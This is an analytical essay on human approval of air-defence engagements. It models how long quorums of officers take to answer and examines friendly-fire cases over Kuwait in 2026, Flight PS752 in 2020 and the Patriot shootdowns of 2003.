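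The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked and Iran answered with missiles and drones against Israel, American forces and the Gulf states. Iran launched more drones at the United Arab Emirates than at any other Gulf state. The Emirates counted 209 on the first day, according to *Gulf militaries claim air-defence success* (Binnie, 2026), and 541 in the first two days, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026). The Washington Institute counted about 4,400 attack drones launched by Iran and its allies at all targets before the ceasefire of 7 April, most of them in the first two or three weeks.

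| Attack | Drones | Drones stopped | Missiles stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, one night, June 2025 | 479 | 460 (96%) | 19 of 20 | TRT World |
| Ukraine, 7 September 2025 | 805 | 747 (93%) | 4 of 13 | DT Next |
| UAE, 28 February 2026 | 209 | 195 (93%) | 132 of 137 | Binnie |
| UAE, 28 February to 1 March 2026 | 541 | 506 (94%) | 152 of 165 | Aletihad |
| UAE, 10 March 2026 alone | 35 | 26 (74%) | 8 of 9 | Aletihad |
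| UAE, 28 February to 10 March 2026 | 1,475 | 1,385 (94%) | 241 of 262 | Aletihad |

These are the defending governments' own figures, and the missiles in the Emirati rows are ballistic. Governments have reasons to report success, and the interception rate depends on how missiles are counted. By 10 March, 19 of the ballistic missiles aimed at the Emirates had fallen into the sea. The defence stopped 92% of the missiles if it tried to hit those 19 and missed, but more than 99% of those it fired at if it let them go because they were going to land in water. Janes, a defence publisher, noted that the first day's figures implied an unprecedented 100% interception rate. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* put the rates that some Gulf states reported at 80 to 90%, which would match Ukraine's best if true.

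Drones did more of the damage than missiles. By 10 March, 90 drones and two ballistic missiles had come down on Emirati territory. JINSA (2026), an American organisation that favours close defence ties with Israel, found that Iran's drones were much harder to detect and defeat than its missiles and scored more than twice as many hits.

Saturation depends on how many drones reach one battery within the same few minutes, which national totals don't show. The share of drones stopped was about the same on a day with 209 as on a night with 805. It was lowest on the Emirates' day with only 35, though one day with so few drones is weak evidence. Even 948 drones in 24 hours is an average of one every 91 seconds for the whole of Ukraine, and on paper one officer could approve every shot at that pace.

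Ukraine and the Emirates both operate Patriot, which has an automatic mode, but their interception rates don't separate shots that a person approved from shots that software fired. In September 2025, Pettyjohn and Campbell still listed AI that speeds up identification and engagement among the emerging technologies that the Pentagon should buy. Automatic warnings have a clearer record. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe how Israel's Home Front Command can turn a radar detection into a public alarm within seconds with no person in the chain, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This success is weak evidence for automatic firing, because a mistaken shot can bring down a friendly aircraft, while a false alarm sends people to a shelter unnecessarily.

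### Three American fighters over Kuwait

Iran's drones also made it harder for defenders to tell what was in the air. The Washington Institute considers this part of the drones' purpose, because a crowded air picture kept defenders under strain even when they shot down most of the incoming weapons. On the third day of the war, an ally shot down three American fighters.

The first official American account was *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. CENTCOM said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters at 7:03 a.m. on 2 March (11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington), during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Many people took "air defences" to mean a missile battery on the ground.

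A day later the Wall Street Journal gave a different account, citing three people familiar with the first reports on the incident. According to Rogoway (2026) on the defence site TWZ, they blamed the pilot of one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, who fired three missiles while several Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays a similar account from Air & Space Forces Magazine, which had its own sources.

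The physical evidence is consistent with this version but does not prove it. Rogoway thought the damage to one of the jets and the survival of all six crew pointed to the small warheads of air-to-air missiles. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that in the videos one F-15E flies straight and level until the explosion. That would fit a heat-seeking missile, because the F-15E has no sensor to warn its crew of one, whereas a radar-guided missile would probably have set off an alarm.

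The Aviationist also asks why identification failed. Both aircraft types carry IFF, but even if the F-15Es gave no valid reply, that alone would not normally justify a shot. Western procedures call for visual identification when other methods fail, and the pilot presumably knew that American jets were operating nearby.

In June, three men said on Iranian state television, with their faces hidden, that they had bombed Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait, from two F-5 fighters flying below 50 feet. They claimed that their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into firing on the Americans, Binnie reported in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026). They had an obvious interest in saying so, but CENTCOM's statement mentions attacks by Iranian aircraft. If enemy jets were in the area, a permission limited to slow drones would have protected the F-15Es but also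 stopped the Kuwaiti pilot from firing at the F-5s.

Nobody has published a finding on the cause. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated the F/A-18 version as fact, but in June Binnie still called it uncorroborated. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in late September that the investigation was continuing and the reasons for the misidentification had not been fully explained. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire and gives no cause.

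If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a trained pilot misidentified three friendly aircraft and decided to fire at each of them. The three decisions were probably not independent, because a pilot who has mistaken one aircraft for an enemy has reason to think the same of others flying near it. A second approver would have helped only if they had different information, such as a ground controller's knowledge of where the Americans were flying. The published accounts don't establish whether anyone on the ground approved the shots, or how many seconds the pilot had to decide.

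A similar incident happened nine months later, this time within the American forces. A US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, just after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles toward shipping and American units in the area. The cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived. A full investigation is under way, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

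Confusion between friend and enemy can also keep a defence from firing. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that nobody fired an interceptor and the drone killed three soldiers.

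## How long several people take to agree, and what their agreement is worth

Some people take longer to answer than others, so a commander who wants a quorum needs to know the chance that enough of its members will approve a shot in the time available to decide.

### The chance that enough people answer

Suppose n officers receive the same request at the same moment, and at least m of them must approve. Let F be the chance that any one officer has answered by time t. If the officers answer independently of each other, the chance that at least m of them have answered by then is:

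**P = Σ C(n, k) × F^k × (1 − F)^(n − k)**, with k running from m to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k officers out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k officers have answered, and the sum covers every case in which k answers are enough.

A simple way to get F is to assume that an officer who has not yet answered is equally likely to do so in any given second. Reply times then follow an exponential distribution, and F = 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average reply time. The table uses an average of 30 seconds and the two budgets from the ship example, which are 14 seconds (rounded down from 14.5) for the fast sea-skimming missile and 66 seconds for the slow one. These figures are illustrative and change a good deal with the assumed reply time.

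| Rule | 14 s budget | 66 s budget | 66 s budget, less 20 s to convene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 38% | 89% | 89% (nobody to convene) |
| Two of three | 33% | 97% | 88% |
| Three of five | 29% | 99% | 93% |
| Three of three | 6% | 70% | 48% |
| Three, one after another | 1% | 38% | 20% |

A majority of five is less likely than one officer to answer in time against the fast missile, and more likely against the slow one. This is because the 14-second budget for the fast missile ends before the median reply time, and the 66-second budget for the slow one ends well after it. The median is the time by which an officer has a 50% chance of having answered, about 21 seconds with these assumptions. At the median, three or more answers out of five are exactly as likely as three or more silences, so the majority also has a 50% chance of being complete. The same holds for any odd number of people.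 Before the median, each officer is more likely to be silent than to have answered, and a majority is even less likely than one officer to be complete. After it, a majority is more likely to be complete, because three of the five can answer in time even if one or two are slow.

Requiring everyone in a group to answer is always slower than asking one person, because the group has to wait for its slowest member. On average, one officer takes 30 seconds to answer, three officers who must all answer take 55, and a group of five that needs only three answers takes about 24.

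These figures assume that every officer receives the request at the same time. In a chain of command, each level asks the one above it, so the delays add up. Three approvals in sequence take 90 seconds on average under the same assumptions. A chain does let the senior officer hear the junior's reasons and avoid dealing with requests that the junior has refused. But against a missile that leaves about a minute to decide, asking three people in turn takes too long more often than not.

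The formula also treats every answer as an approval. If each officer approves a genuine threat only 90% of the time, F falls by a tenth. The chance of approval within 66 seconds is then 80% for one officer, 94% when three of five must approve, and 51% when all three of three must approve, in which case a single mistaken refusal blocks the shot.

### Getting the approvers together

Before several officers can judge a track, somebody has to call them, and they have to find it on their displays. If this takes 20 seconds, no time is left to decide on the fast missile, so no group can approve that shot. For the slow missile, the same delay lowers the chance that three of five officers approve in time from 99% to about 93%.

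One officer already at the console doesn't need time to convene. If convening takes 20 seconds, three of five officers are more likely than that one officer to answer in time only when more than about 57 seconds are available, which is also the time the Mach 10 glider in the earlier example leaves. A ballistic missile with a range of 300 km and satellite warning leaves about 140 seconds. Both the single officer and the majority then answer in time more than 99% of the time, so speed is hardly a reason to prefer one approver.

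Twenty seconds is a reasonable time for officers on duty with an open line to reach agreement, but it is far too short for the North Atlantic Council, where NATO's member governments decide by consensus.

The formula also assumes that whether one officer responds doesn't depend on whether the others do. But an overloaded network can cut off all five at once, and then having two spare approvers doesn't help.

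### Estimates from air-defence crews

Armed forces rarely publish measurements of how long their crews take to decide. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) models the 11-person team that runs air defence for a US Navy carrier group from an Aegis cruiser. Its timings rest on the judgement of five specialists with 5 to 15 years of experience, not on measurements of real crews. The specialists suggested that an aggressive decision-maker takes at most 10 seconds over a task, a balanced one 20 and a cautious one 30. The simulation picks a time at random between zero and that maximum, so the averages are 5, 10 and 15 seconds. In the simulation, fatigue lengthens these times, and experience shortens them by 10 or 20%.

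These times are much shorter than the 30-second average in the table. If each officer takes up to 20 seconds, the median is 10 seconds, which is now within the 14-second budget for the fast missile. One officer then answers in time in 72% of cases, and at least three of five do in 87%. Three officers asked in turn still finish in time in only 6% of cases, and a 20-second delay to convene still rules out any group. Against the slow missile, three balanced officers asked in turn always finish in time, because they need at most 60 seconds.

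The simulated times also cover only one person's task, and an engagement involves several people. On the cruiser, one person operates the radar, another sends IFF queries, a tactical action officer decides on classification and weapons release, and a missile supervisor fires on orders. Some of this work can overlap, but an extra approver would usually add time to an already long sequence.

If approval comes late, the evidence may be too old to act on. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated a coastal defence against drones in which two uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle respond to an intruder. The software releases a mission only when a confirmed threat and a supervisor's authorization are both valid at the same time. A confirmed threat expires after 10 seconds unless the sensors confirm it again, and an authorization expires after 15. If approval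 arrives 20 seconds after the last confirmation, the threat is no longer valid and the software does not release the mission.

The researchers chose these time limits and set the supervisor's decision as a software option, so the simulation doesn't show how fast people answer. If officers take 30 seconds to reply on average, one officer has a 28% chance of answering within 10 seconds, and the chance that at least three of five do so is 14%. Designers could give the officers more time by accepting older evidence, but that evidence would give a less accurate position, because a slow drone moves 500 metres in 10 seconds and the fast sea-skimmer moves 8 km. The simulation already accepts some evidence for slightly too long. Its software dates a confirmed threat from the moment of confirmation, so camera evidence that is about two seconds old can count as fresh for another 10 seconds.

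### Separate mistakes and shared ones

Suppose each officer has a 10% chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. If their mistakes are independent, three officers will all be wrong only 0.1% of the time, and at least three of five will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. Independence is the best case for a quorum, because a few extra seconds would then prevent most mistaken shots.

Officers who look at the same display do not make independent mistakes. Let c be the chance that the display itself is wrong in a way that misleads everyone, and let e be the chance that an officer makes a mistake when the display is right. For a group of m people who must all agree:

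**chance of a mistaken approval = c + (1 − c) × e^m**

If c is 4% and e is 6.25%, one officer is wrong 10% of the time, as before. Three officers are all wrong slightly more than 4% of the time, about 40 times as often as if their errors were independent. A hundred officers would still all be wrong at least 4% of the time, and they would take far longer to reply.

Officers can also introduce shared errors themselves. Calfee and Rowe describe research on the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The research found that officers confused track numbers and held to an initial threat assessment despite new information. If the first officer tells the others that a track is hostile, they may adopt the same assessment before looking at the evidence. Borghoff and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hermanns and Teubner in which time pressure made people worse at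 telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, especially on complex tasks. Three hurried officers who approve the same software recommendation may therefore be little more reliable than one.

A group can reduce c by giving its members different sources. One officer could check the track against civil flight schedules, another could try to reach the aircraft by radio, and a third could look at a separate radar. But each source takes time to consult and depends on a working link to the person who is about to fire.

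### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that hosted American and allied troops. It expected the United States to strike back, so it placed mobile air-defence units around the capital and put them on their highest alert.

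The unit that fired was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. Its operator needed a coordination centre's permission to fire. The main accounts are two Iranian reports and a Canadian analysis. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization published *PS752 Accident Investigation* in 2020, and Iran's final report followed in March 2021. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) drew partly on classified intelligence.

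According to Iran, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54 and failed to realign its direction system with north. Everything on the display was therefore 105 degrees out (107 in the earlier report). The airliner was coming from the airport to the southeast, but it seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The Canadian timeline, which takes most of its times from the Iranian reports, runs as follows in Tehran time:

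- **06:12:** PS752 takes off.
- **06:13:56:** the operator detects it and probably mistakes it for an incoming cruise missile.
- **06:14:19:** the operator tries to report the target to the coordination centre, according to Iran. The message doesn't get through.
- **06:14:39:** the operator fires a missile without having received an answer.
- **06:14:56:** the cockpit voice recorder picks up a sound like a detonation.
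- **06:15:09:** the operator fires a second missile.
- **06:18:23:** the aircraft crashes.

The operator therefore fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after the reported call. Three days after the shoot-down, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard Corps' aerospace force, said the operator had "10 seconds to decide". The Iranian timeline doesn't support that figure. The earlier report gives 45 seconds from detection to launch, with a tolerance of 3 seconds on each time, and also gives 20 seconds from the call to the launch. Hajizadeh may have meant only the final choice, after the call had failed, but he gave no breakdown.

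The operator probably had longer than 43 seconds. The second launch came 30 seconds after the first, while the radar was still tracking the aircraft, so the system could apparently still fire at it. The comparison is imperfect, because the first missile had probably damaged the aircraft by then, and a real cruise missile might have been too close to stop. But if the operator could have waited another 30 seconds, the coordination centre would have had 50 seconds to answer instead of 20. If replies over a working line take 30 seconds on average, that raises the chance of an answer from 49% to 81%.

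Even a reply after the launch might have saved the aircraft. Missile experts told the Canadian team that an operator can probably stop a Tor missile from hitting its target by cutting off its radar guidance before the intercept, which in this case meant within 17 seconds. An order to stop can still come too late, as a cease-fire order did on the American cruiser Gettysburg in 2024.

Under Iran's procedure, an operator who could not reach the coordination centre and received no command to fire had no authority to shoot. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization describes this rule as "another error prevention layer". The procedure kept a human in the loop at the centre, but the operator fired without receiving a command.

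Canada accepts much of Iran's account. Its team judged the misalignment likely, found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the shoot-down. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also calls the account plausible in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), but notes that Iran provided no evidence for it and did not explain why the required communication failed.

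The Canadian team could not confirm that the operator ever made the call. Hajizadeh had suggested that jamming or a congested network caused an outage. Canada found no sign of jamming and thought overload was the more likely cause of any outage, either because the network lacked capacity or because staff at the centre had too much to process. A general failure should also have affected other batteries, but Iran has not reported that it did. If staff at the centre were too busy to take one call, a quorum rule that made the operator call three offices would have added to the load.

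Iran and Canada disagree most about the coordination centre. Iran's final report concentrates on the operator and treats the military's wider conduct as outside its scope. Global Affairs Canada argues that the centre should have spotted the 105-degree error long before PS752 took off. Nine other flights left the airport that morning, four of them after the reported move. With the display misaligned, those four would probably have appeared to come from the wrong direction. Iran says the unit was on standby until 06:07, which would explain why nobody noticed. Canada finds that hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert. It infers from Iran's stated procedures, without any record of the conversations, that the operator and the centre very likely discussed earlier flights.

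Both governments have a stake in the dispute. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and in its report it places most of the blame on a junior crew. Canada lost 55 citizens, was seeking reparations, and used classified sources that outsiders can't check. Still, Canada accepted several Iranian claims in its analysis that it could have disputed, and Iran has released little to support its own version, though it has the unit's recordings and the witnesses.

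In either version, the centre was the approver most likely to catch the mistake. By Iran's account, the military had cleared PS752 to start its engines at about 05:55, and a joint civil-military centre had its flight data. Nobody outside Iran knows whether that information reached the Tor's commanders. A second approver inside the vehicle would have been less useful. A Tor normally has a crew of three or four, including a vehicle commander, and to anyone who trusted the same display, the aircraft would have appeared to be approaching from Iraq. But according to the experts Canada consulted, the misalignment should not have affected the aircraft's displayed speed or climb. A second crew member might therefore have noticed that the supposed cruise missile was climbing, although the experts didn't know how precisely the unit showed altitude.

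Iran's rule also relied on the operator to obey it, since the vehicle could fire without the centre's consent. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, the software does not release a mission without a valid authorization, and it released none in the runs where authorization was missing. They also tested a safety veto on the commands of a compromised vehicle controller. When the controller itself was supposed to enforce the veto, it ignored it, and none of the collisions were prevented. An independent gate between the controller and the autopilot prevented all of them. These were simulated drones, and a confused operator differs from hacked software, but the Tor had the same weakness, because the operator applied the rule that was meant to check their own judgement.

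If the launcher had needed a code from the centre to fire, the crew would not have shot down PS752. They would also have been unable to fire if the line had failed during a real cruise missile attack, which Iran was expecting that night. The written rule already required the crew to accept that risk, and a physical lock would have enforced the rule. A government that will not accept the risk can give the crew a second line to another command post, or permission to fire without approval under narrow conditions, such as when the target is flying low and isn't climbing.

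Iranian officials also had about four hours, between the missile attack on the Iraqi bases at about 02:00 and the airliner's departure at 06:12, in which they could have closed the airspace over Tehran. They judged the risk of misidentifying flights leaving the capital to be "low", cleared some air routes near the Iraqi border, and required military approval before each departure. Canada thinks Iran's Supreme Council for National Security very likely had the final word on such matters. If so, a group with hours to deliberate made the decision that allowed the airliner to fly near a battery on high alert.

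## Patriot's automatic mode and the 2003 shoot-downs of friendly aircraft

Unlike Iran's Tor crew, which fired without the approval its rules required, the American Patriot crew that killed two British airmen over Kuwait in March 2003 had stayed within its rules. Commanders then added a human check before launch, but Patriot interceptors destroyed a US Navy fighter ten days after the first incident. After that, the Air Force took over the decision on every shot. Patriot had operated under three approval rules in about two weeks, which makes the episode a rough test of requiring extra approval.

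### An automatic mode borrowed from a nuclear defence

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot operator approves each shot. Hawley, who worked on studies of the system before the Army fielded it in January 1984, considers this mode only slightly more automated than Hawk, Patriot's immediate predecessor. Automatic mode was a much bigger change. An engineer at a main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted its firing logic from Safeguard, the nuclear-war system that ran almost without human help.

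Patriot's automatic mode worked in much the same way. Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators could influence the logic while an engagement ran. A crew could leave the mode on, switch it off or abort an interceptor already in flight, but it could do little in between. (A separate setting determined whether the crew or the software labelled tracks as friendly or hostile.)

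Patriot's designers included the automatic mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Some in the Army wanted it to be the normal mode. Hawley's early studies suggested it was unsuitable against aircraft because its logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use it.

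Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq fired Scuds in the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched from semi-automatic to automatic mode because semi-automatic did not give them enough support for these engagements. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none. After the war, the Army was confident in automatic mode and kept using it.

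That confidence rested partly on a disputed record. The military and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, claimed success rates of up to 80% in 1991, but Congress's General Accounting Office later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a December 2004 news story copied on NBC News Clone.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automated command and urged the Army to be cautious with automatic mode. The Army did not follow this advice and instead reduced its crews' experience and training. After the 2003 shoot-downs, a warrant officer from the investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This account is Hawley's own and favours Hawley, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, independently reached similar conclusions about the automation.

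### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), it had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A crew could therefore lawfully fire on a friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified as an anti-radiation missile.

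The most detailed public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground staff had tested its IFF before engine start and found it working, and on the way home the crew noted that the switches were in the right position. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the flight. It thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the IFF equipment. Some failures of this kind might not trigger a cockpit warning.

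At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the Tornado had just begun its descent and was a little under 18,000 feet when its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The Board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The display showed a missile coming directly at the battery. The system sent an IFF query and received no answer. The battery fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator, Kevin Main and David Williams.

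The battery also had very little outside information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It could query the encrypted IFF code, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy (2013), in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left the crew with only one means of identification, which failed.

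The Board thought the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, it would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The missing data link probably mattered more because, in the Board's view, officers with the wider air picture could probably have recognized a returning aircraft even without a working IFF.

Sources disagree on how long the crew had to decide. The British Board says about one minute, and adds that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, says less than 10 seconds. The Board's figure has better support, since the Board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley gives his figure in passing,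 in a remark about ballistic missiles.

The difference determines whether asking for help was realistic. Suppose, as before, that each person takes 30 seconds on average to answer, and the neighbouring battery has to relay the question to the battalion. Both would answer within a minute 59% of the time, but within 10 seconds only 4% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the crew approved the shot or only failed to stop an automatic launch. The Board writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone approved it, but Hawley implies that batteries were using automatic mode at the time.

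The two governments emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, said that a failure in the aircraft's transponder had led the system to misidentify it. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British Board agreed that the crew had followed its rules, but listed those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the training and the battery's isolation.

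Later American findings weaken the transponder explanation. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises. An Army lessons-learned briefing had already described electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). If friendly aircraft often failed to answer, a missing reply was poor evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The software still counted it toward the hostile label, and the rules then allowed the crew to fire on that label.

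Planners wrote the procedures for returning aircraft well before the flight, without taking account of where the Patriot batteries stood and where they could fire. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights. The Board thought that a route planned around the batteries might have kept the aircraft out of danger. Unlike the Patriot crew, the planners had time to consult other people about the route.

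### The F-16 that fired first

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. Fox News, citing a Central Command briefing, reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the battery had locked on in preparation for firing.

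Pilots already had reason to fear Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the writer Lambeth, who reported that several allied crews had released decoy strips, manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft to make a Patriot break its lock. The calls were an improvised veto that worked only if the pilot could reach a controller and the controller could reach the battery before anyone fired.

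StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The site gives no source, and the official accounts don't mention it. If this is true, nobody was at the controls to stop a launch.

### The launchers on standby and the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking and classifying objects, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In principle, this restored human control over firing while keeping the software's speed.

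Crews had good reason to want such a check. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, described the system displaying missiles that did not exist and labelling friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. On one occasion a Raytheon technician ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

Ten days after the Tornado, on 2 April, the check failed. Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and Hawley's account together give the first five steps of this sequence:

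1. Two Navy F/A-18s are flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk and pass near Karbala in central Iraq.
2. A Patriot battery reports an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion command post, the Information Coordination Central. The command post also designates the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reports a missile as well, and concludes that the missile is heading for it and the troops it is defending.
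4. The battalion's tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement there, orders: "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries are in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fires. Two interceptors go up.
6. Lieutenant Nathan White, one of the pilots, radios that he can see the launches and tries to evade, but the interceptors destroy his aircraft in less than 10 seconds and kill him. This step comes from White's father, who relayed in interviews what Navy officials had said, according to NBC News Clone.

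According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. American doctrine separates the authority to commit to a target from the authority to engage it, but the standby arrangement combined them, because returning a launcher to ready was the last step of preparation and, if a hostile track was on the screen, also the order to fire.

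The published version of the official account differs. The Washington Post wrote that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The copy of the NBC story quotes the summary as saying that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two interceptors launched. This wording fits Hawley's account better than the Post's paraphrase. The summary also states that staff violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but does not explain how.

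Hawley and Central Command also disagree about what the radar had detected. Central Command says that operators at both batteries and the command post mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says that the system had produced a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference, and that the jet was nearby. The PAC-3, Patriot's newest interceptor, turns on its own seeker as it approaches the target. In Hawley's account, it searched for a missile, found none, and hit the F/A-18.

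Each version leaves something unexplained. The Washington Post noted that the summary does not explain how operators confused an aircraft with a much faster missile. Hawley does not explain why two batteries reported the same missile if it did not exist, although interference could have affected both radars at once. The Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. A controller who knew the Navy's flight plans could have corrected the error if the software had misread a real aircraft, but if there was nothing on that track, the useful check was another sensor that detected nothing there.

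The extra reports made the mistake worse in both versions. According to Central Command, the corroboration made operators at all three sites "increasingly confident" that they were tracking one hostile missile. If the rules had required approval from both batteries and the command post, all three would probably have given it. The sites shared the same errors, as officers do when they judge the same display, and people mistook agreement between the sites for independent confirmation.

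Investigators also differed over blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who had failed to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight bias. Central Command announced in December 2004, more than 20 months after the event, that no disciplinary action was warranted. The timing supports Hawley. If the interceptors hit within about 10 seconds of launch, the director had only that long to notice that an order to prepare had caused a launch, doubt a track that three sites had confirmed, and send the abort command. An officer who takes 30 seconds on average to answer a question would answer within 10 seconds 28% of the time at best, even without having to change their mind.

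### Two fratricides in 11 engagements

The Army Research Laboratory report counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were fratricides. (In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley loosely calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", but the system had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.)

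This figure is the share of engaged tracks that turned out to be friendly. It is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 cases. If the engagements were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

The danger to any one flight was far smaller. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one in about 20,500. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile engaged, and that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Even a low error rate was therefore almost certain to produce some mistaken tracks. Because there were so few real targets, even a few shots at these tracks made up a large share of all shots.

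Limiting fratricides to 1% of Patriot's engagements would have been hard. With the same nine missiles to engage, the system could have shot down at most one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties, an error rate about 22 times lower than the one in 2003. The existing error rate might have been acceptable in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board similarly criticised the largely automatic procedures as suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to this war.

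The count also excludes the F-16 incident, because Patriot did not fire. It leaves out every false track that somebody caught in time and the missiles that Patriot did not engage. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson who said that crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* says that a later Army history did not fully account for why Patriot failed to target several others.

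Patriot did well against missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of its nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The automation that contributed to the fratricides also helped Patriot do this, so the question is whether the Army could have defended as well against missiles without the fratricides.

### When the Air Force had to approve every shot

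Patriot units worked under the operational control of the Air Force. Burnham reports in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* that three days after the F/A-18 was lost, Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, told reporters that the coalition had taken every measure to avoid such incidents but that battlefield conditions did not always allow it to eliminate them. Hawley reports that the Air Force responded by denying Patriot units any engagement authority, even in self-defence. A battery could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically authorized the shot.

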